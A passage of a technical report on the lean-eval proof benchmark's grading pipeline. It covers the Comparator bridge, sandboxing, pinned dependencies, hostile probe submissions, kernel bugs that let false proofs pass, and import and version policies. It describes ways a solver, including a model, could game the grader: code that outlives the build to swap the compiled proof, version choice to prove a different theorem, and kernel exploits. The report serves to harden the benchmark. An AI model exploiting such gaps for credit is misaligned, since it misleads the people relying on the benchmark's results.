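The namespace gives the solver's theorem the full name `Submission.target`, so it doesn't clash with the official one. A third file, `Solution.lean`, connects the two. The tool generates this bridge along with the project, and it looks roughly like this:

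```
import Mathlib
import Submission

theorem target (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) : 4 < n * n := by
  exact Submission.target n h
```

The bridge repeats the official statement and proves it by citing the solver's theorem. Comparator then compares `Solution.lean` with `Challenge.lean` in the usual way.

The solver can't change the bridge's text but could still change its meaning, because the bridge imports the submission and any global instances in it. If the meaning changes, Comparator rejects the bridge. An honest solver can also trigger this rejection if their helper file contains a global notation that affects the official statement. Declaring the notation local prevents this.

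In another respect, the bridge makes the grader more lenient. Comparator tests the bridge for syntactic equality, not the solver's own statement. The solver's theorem only has to fit where the bridge cites it, and definitional equality is enough for that. A solver could therefore state the conclusion as `n * n > 4`, which a direct comparison would reject, although `4 < n ^ 2` would still fail. The bridge should also prevent mismatches like the one in Eric Wieser's `foo` example, because none of the solver's definitions come before the statement in the same file.

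The solver may change only `Submission.lean` and Lean files in the folder `Submission/`. The benchmark fixes everything else, including the build file and the configuration that lists the permitted axioms. According to *lean eval*, the tool that checks proposed edits to the repository itself is looser and lets people modify `Solution.lean` too. This inconsistency is probably harmless, since Comparator is designed to handle a `Solution.lean` written by an adversary.

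### A clean copy for each run

LeanEval's *Submit* explains how the hosted grader enforces this ownership. A solver names a GitHub repository and one commit, a saved state of the files with a 40-character identifier. The grader takes a fresh copy of the problem's project and copies in only the files the solver owns. It ignores any altered `Challenge.lean` or build file in the repository.

This satisfies Comparator's assumption that no untrusted file has run in the project before. The projects still share one set of compiled libraries, since giving every problem a separate copy of Mathlib would be wasteful. In the November 2026 version, the sandbox lets a submission read this set but not write to it, so one submission can't alter the Mathlib that the next one uses.

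LeanEval's security notes from spring 2026 list 18 evaluation steps and state whether each runs the solver's code. Only one does, the build of `Solution.lean` inside the sandbox. The preparation before that build may download Mathlib's compiled files but must not build anything the solver controls.

In April, a change to the preparation step broke this rule, and the maintainers reverted it in May. The fault was one of untrusted code running outside the sandbox. None of the automatic tests in the notes checks the preparation step directly. To fix the fault, the maintainers now allow only two commands in that step, one to update the list of dependencies and one to fetch compiled files.

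### Why the dependencies have exact commits

The grader relies on other people's software: Comparator, the exporter, the sandbox and several small GitHub programs that download code and install languages. Developers usually refer to such software by a branch, like `main`, or a version tag, but both can later be pointed at different code. If the grader looked up `main` each time it installed the sandbox, whoever controlled that branch could change the grader without touching lean-eval.

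Unlike a movable label, a commit identifier always refers to the same files, so the security notes give one for each dependency, along with exact version numbers for Go and Python. A script searches the repository's automation files for movable labels and blocks any change that introduces one.

The maintainers adopted this policy early, but not from the start. In the README from 30 April 2026, preserved in *lean eval*, they told solvers to install landrun from its main branch because the latest release lacked fixes that Comparator needed. According to the notes, they switched to a fixed commit on 4 May. By late June, the instructions in *lean eval* included a warning in capitals against using `main`.

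Pinning commits also delays bug fixes. To adopt a newer version, the maintainers have to change the identifier in several files across two repositories, pass three automatic checks and run two more by hand. That much work is reasonable for a security tool, but it means a grader can keep using a faulty checker for some time after it has been fixed. In late June, lean-eval still used a version of Comparator from before May.

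### What the probes test

The maintainers also wrote small hostile submissions, called probes, that try to do something the sandbox should prevent:

- **Writes outside the project.** The probe tries to write to five places, including the home directory and a link that leads out of the project. Only the write inside the project's `.lake` folder may succeed.
- **Leaked secrets.** Programs pass named values called environment variables to the programs they start, and some of these hold passwords. The probe sets decoy passwords and checks what the submission's code can see. Only five harmless variables may appear.
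- **Code that runs too early.** A submission with commands that print a marker goes through a preparation command that should only set up paths. If the marker appears, the solver's code has run outside the sandbox.
- **Changes after the build.** This probe tests whether submitted code can outlive the build and replace the compiled proof before the export.

The write probe is the most important, because landrun gives no warning when it runs a program without protection. The write and secrets probes both run on every proposed change to the benchmark and again before each submission. The secrets probe sensibly lists what may be visible, because a list of forbidden names would miss a newly added password.

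In May the last probe did no damage because the sandbox let submitted code start only Lean. The maintainers describe this as an assumption they would have to retest after any update. A successful replacement would gain the solver less than the notes suggest, because Comparator would still compare the statement in the replaced file and check its proof. The theorem would still have a valid proof, but the archived source could differ from the proof that earned the credit.

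Probes can only test the situation they recreate. The write probe builds a mock project and, according to the notes, could pass wrongly if Comparator's real settings ever differed from those in the mock.

### From spring to November

Three versions of the README, together with the security notes, show how the checking changed over the year:

| | April and May 2026 | Late June 2026 | November 2026 |
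|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Separate installation | Separate installation, same commit | Comes with Lean, as `lake comparator` |
| Sandbox | landrun, from `main` and then a fixed commit | landrun, fixed commit | bubblewrap 0.12.0 |
| Second kernel | Off | Not among the required tools | nanoda, always required |
| Libraries for solutions | Mathlib | Mathlib | Mathlib, Lean Pool, CFSG, Stacks |
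| Lean version | 4.30.0-rc2 for the exporter | 4.32.0-rc1 | 4.35.0 or 4.36.0-rc2 |

Until the summer, solvers who wanted to test a proof on their own machines had to install three programs and build two of them with the right version of Lean. If the versions differed, Lean reported an "incompatible header" in the compiled file, and the README included a note that this error never meant a fault in the proof. The exporter, Comparator and both kernels now come in one package with Lean, so their versions always match. `lake comparator` also has a trusted copy of the statement, which `lake check` lacks.

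The spring security notes had listed the lack of a second kernel as a weak point. The maintainers had left nanoda off because it had a problem handling strings, and they acknowledged that a bug in Lean's kernel could then earn someone credit for a false proof. The new requirement would have caught some, but not all, of the summer's bad proofs.

Keeping nanoda up to date would have stopped the Collatz proof, but packaging the kernels together makes this harder. A grader that stays on Lean 4.35.0 now also stays on that release's version of nanoda, and lean-eval has dropped the setting that let people supply another copy. The two kernels still have different authors, but the grader can no longer update them separately.

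In the November version, the test program also removes the solver's folders from the list of places where the system looks for programs and libraries before it runs Comparator. A submitted file with the same name as a checker therefore can't take that checker's place.

### Results from before the kernel repairs

lean-eval had been accepting results for three months when Lean's developers began repairing the kernel in July. In late June it used Lean 4.32.0-rc1, which almost certainly had the fault behind the false Collatz proof, and no second kernel was there to catch it.

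LeanEval's *lean-eval-leaderboard* (2026) describes accepted results as "sticky". Once the leaderboard marks a problem as solved by a given user and model, nobody changes or removes the record, even if the user later submits something that fails. This is fair to a solver whose proof breaks when Mathlib changes. But the rule makes no exception for a proof that should never have passed, and LeanEval's documentation mentions no recheck of earlier results after the summer.

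The risk is probably small. The known exploits needed deliberately constructed input, and most of the problems have known proofs, so a capable system could solve them without an exploit. But a model might still take a shortcut when a real proof is available, and rechecking would be fairly easy. Each record contains the exact commits of the benchmark and the submission, so someone could rebuild the old project with its old Lean version, export the proof as plain data and check it with current kernels, without adapting the proof to a newer Mathlib.

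For early results, this depends on whether the submitters have kept their repositories. The submission service that opened on 2 September stores an encrypted copy of every submission before evaluating it, and may keep the copy indefinitely, even if the submission fails. By default it also publishes accepted proofs two months after acceptance, so outsiders can check them. A solver with a private repository can refuse publication, and the leaderboard then shows the result without the proof.

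### Which libraries may a solution import?

In spring, solvers could use all of Mathlib but had to include any other code in the submission itself. By November, they could also import three more libraries: Lean Pool, CFSG and Stacks. CFSG is the usual abbreviation for the classification of finite simple groups, and Stacks is presumably named after the Stacks Project, a large online reference work on algebraic geometry. The README still has the old sentence about including other code further down, but the generated projects list the three libraries as dependencies, so the new rule applies.

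Problem statements and their helper files may not import any of the three libraries. The generator does not build projects that break this rule. Some statements do import a different library, Tau Ceti.

The README doesn't explain the distinction, but it fits what Comparator can and cannot check. If a solution cites a lemma from CFSG, nobody has to take the lemma on trust, because Comparator rechecks its proof. If a statement used a definition from CFSG, the kernels could confirm only that the definition is well formed. A person would have to read it to know whether it means what its name suggests. Each library that statements may import adds to what reviewers must read, and the maintainers have evidently accepted this for Tau Ceti.

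In practice, some libraries on the official list were unusable. Compiled files work only with the Lean version and the libraries they were compiled with, and a project can contain only one Mathlib. CFSG's files were for Lean 4.35.0-rc3. The Stacks files were for the right Lean version, 4.35.0, but a different revision of Mathlib, because lean-eval had chosen the revision that Tau Ceti used. Imports of either library therefore failed the compatibility check until someone published matching files. The versions had diverged quickly, since *lean eval* shows that the benchmark still used 4.35.0-rc3 on 22 October.

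### Four reasons for an import list

Graders restrict imports for soundness, fairness, cost and reproducibility, and the right list depends on which of these the setter cares about.

**Soundness** was the original reason. Comparator almost removes it for solutions, but not for statements.

**Fairness** is a concern because if an importable library already contains the theorem, a one-line proof counts as a solution but is no evidence that the solver can formalize hard mathematics. The README describes compatibility checks for the three new libraries but no check for overlap with the problems. Changing the list also affects comparisons over time, since a solver in May had to formalize background that a solver in December may be able to import. The recorded benchmark commit shows which list applied, but the ranking counts both results equally.

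An import list mainly determines what mathematics solvers can use without copying it. The list can't keep outside mathematics out of a solution, because solvers may copy as many files into `Submission/` as they like. A company with a large private library can do this for every problem. To prevent this, a grader would have to limit the size of submissions, which would also exclude long original proofs.

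Importing a library saves compilation time. When solvers copy a library into their submission, Lean has to compile the copy from source in every evaluation. An imported library comes as compiled files, and lean-eval downloads only the parts that a solution uses. If a file is missing, the evaluation stops instead of starting a long compilation. Importing does not save checking time, because the kernels still have to check the imported proofs. Copying also matters for licensing, because solvers who agree to publication release their files under an open licence and need the right to do so for every file they copied. The release does not include imported libraries.

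Reproducibility depends more on fixing library revisions than on keeping the list of allowed libraries short. If a solution could import the current version of any library, it might not compile a month later, and nobody could then repeat the check. lean-eval therefore fixes the revision of each library, which led to the trouble with CFSG and Stacks. With looser versions, those imports might have worked sooner, but the same submission could have passed one day and failed the next.

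### One text under two versions of Lean

In November 2026 the benchmark supported two versions of Lean, each with its own revisions of Mathlib and Tau Ceti. The maintainers write each statement once. Automatic tests require it to compile under both versions without unexpected warnings, but they do not compare the terms that the two versions produce.

The difference between versions doesn't matter within a single evaluation, because the grader builds the trusted copy and the solution with the same version, so Comparator fixes the meaning exactly. But nobody has ensured that the trusted copy states the same theorem in both versions, so two solvers using different versions may both get credit for a problem after proving different things.

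A change in Lean itself shows how this can happen. `Float` is Lean's type for the approximate decimal numbers that processors use. Until version 4.33.0 it had no logical content, so the kernel had no information about how such numbers behave. The Lean Language Reference reports that the type now has a full logical definition. As a result, the claim that 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3 in this arithmetic, a well-known effect of rounding, has a one-word proof. In earlier versions the same statement compiled, but nobody could prove it without native computation. This change doesn't affect lean-eval, because both of its versions come after it. A similar change in Mathlib between two supported revisions would affect lean-eval, for example a change to the value that a definition gives in a degenerate case.

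A solver who noticed such a difference could exploit it, because the service reads the Lean version from a file in the submission, which lets the solver choose which of the two theorems to prove. The solver can choose only versions that the maintainers have approved, and the receipt records the choice, so someone could find the affected results later. The catalog also gives each statement a revision number, but that number presumably stays the same when Mathlib changes, because the statement's text does not change.

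Comparing terms the way Comparator does would make the tests too strict, because Comparator also compares every definition that a statement uses. After the redefinition of the Boolean "and" in Lean 4.34.0, for example, the tests would report a difference in every statement that uses "and", even though no value had changed. Comparing only the statements' own terms would give fewer false alarms but would miss changes inside definitions, which are the dangerous ones. A workable compromise might be to list the differing definitions that each statement uses and have a person read the ones from Mathlib.

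Supporting two versions is convenient because some statements and libraries are ready for a new version before others, and solvers' tools may lag behind. Supporting only one would avoid the difficulty, but the maintainers are open about what they leave unchecked.

### A course, two competitions and open problems

Graders built for other purposes have different rules. The *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which grew out of Robert Lewis's work on grading course assignments, starts from a file in which the instructor has assigned points to each exercise. Students replace each `sorry` with a proof and submit the whole file. They don't supply the surrounding project, so they can import only what the instructor has installed.

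By default, the autograder allows only the axioms of Lean's core, but the instructor can allow others or set a separate list for a single exercise. In one example, students must show that if double negations always cancel, then every proposition is either true or false. The exercise excludes `Classical.choice` because in Lean the conclusion follows directly from that axiom, so students could skip the point of the exercise. A proof that used it would still be sound, so the rule is about fairness, like excluding a library that contains the answer.

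The course grader can also go further than lean-eval with definitions. An instructor who asks students to write a function that reverses a list already has a correct version. The autograder tries to prove that the student's function equals the instructor's, using only permitted tactics. It can reject a correct function if those tactics can't prove the two equal, and according to its documentation, nobody should rely on the feature yet. lean-eval can't use this approach where no reference answer exists.

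The Lean FRO developed Comparator to support the AIMO competitions, but AIMO's third Progress Prize, held on Kaggle, was not a Lean contest. It scored only final answers, so it needed no import list. In December 2025, Deleted User 968128 (2025) posted the leaderboard to the Lean community's chat in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, and Kevin Buzzard, an adviser to AIMO, replied that it had nothing to do with Lean.

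The *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* requires Lean, at least in its second stage. Entrants submit a program that decides whether one algebraic law implies another. Each answer must come with a Lean certificate, either a proof of the implication or a finite example in which the first law holds and the second fails. The organizers publish the judge, so entrants can run the code that decides the official result at home. Like lean-eval's local test, this lets honest entrants find a false rejection before it affects their official result. It also lets a dishonest entrant search for gaps in private, but a strong checker is a better response to that risk than a secret judge.

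For famous open problems, the difficulty is agreeing on a statement before anyone claims a proof. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) called for ready-made, trusted copies of these statements that work with Comparator and import nothing outside Mathlib. Rute thought two existing collections came close, but both relied heavily on other files. Elliot Glazer wanted to go further by giving each problem a single file that anyone could paste into Lean's online editor, so that both sides of a dispute would see the same error message. Rute worried that this mainly suited authors who couldn't set up a Lean project.

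Rute's rule is also meant to protect the meaning of the statement. Many people use and review Mathlib's definitions, but perhaps only one author has read a definition written for a single conjecture. Boris Alexeev considered wrong formal statements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

Joseph Myers pointed out that the rule depends on unfinished work. Formal Conjectures, one of the two collections, had more than 4,000 lines of definitions and lemmas that had yet to be moved to Mathlib. Before a definition can move, its author usually has to prove enough basic facts to show that it means what it should, and making it convenient for serious proofs takes more work. Yaël Dillies, whom Google DeepMind was paying to do roughly this, was then working on random and planar graphs, which appear in many of Paul Erdős's problems.

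lean-eval mostly follows Rute's advice, since it asks for problems that mathematicians can state with Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of additions. For subjects that Mathlib doesn't yet cover, the choice is between leaving a problem out and asking reviewers to trust another library, as lean-eval does with Tau Ceti.
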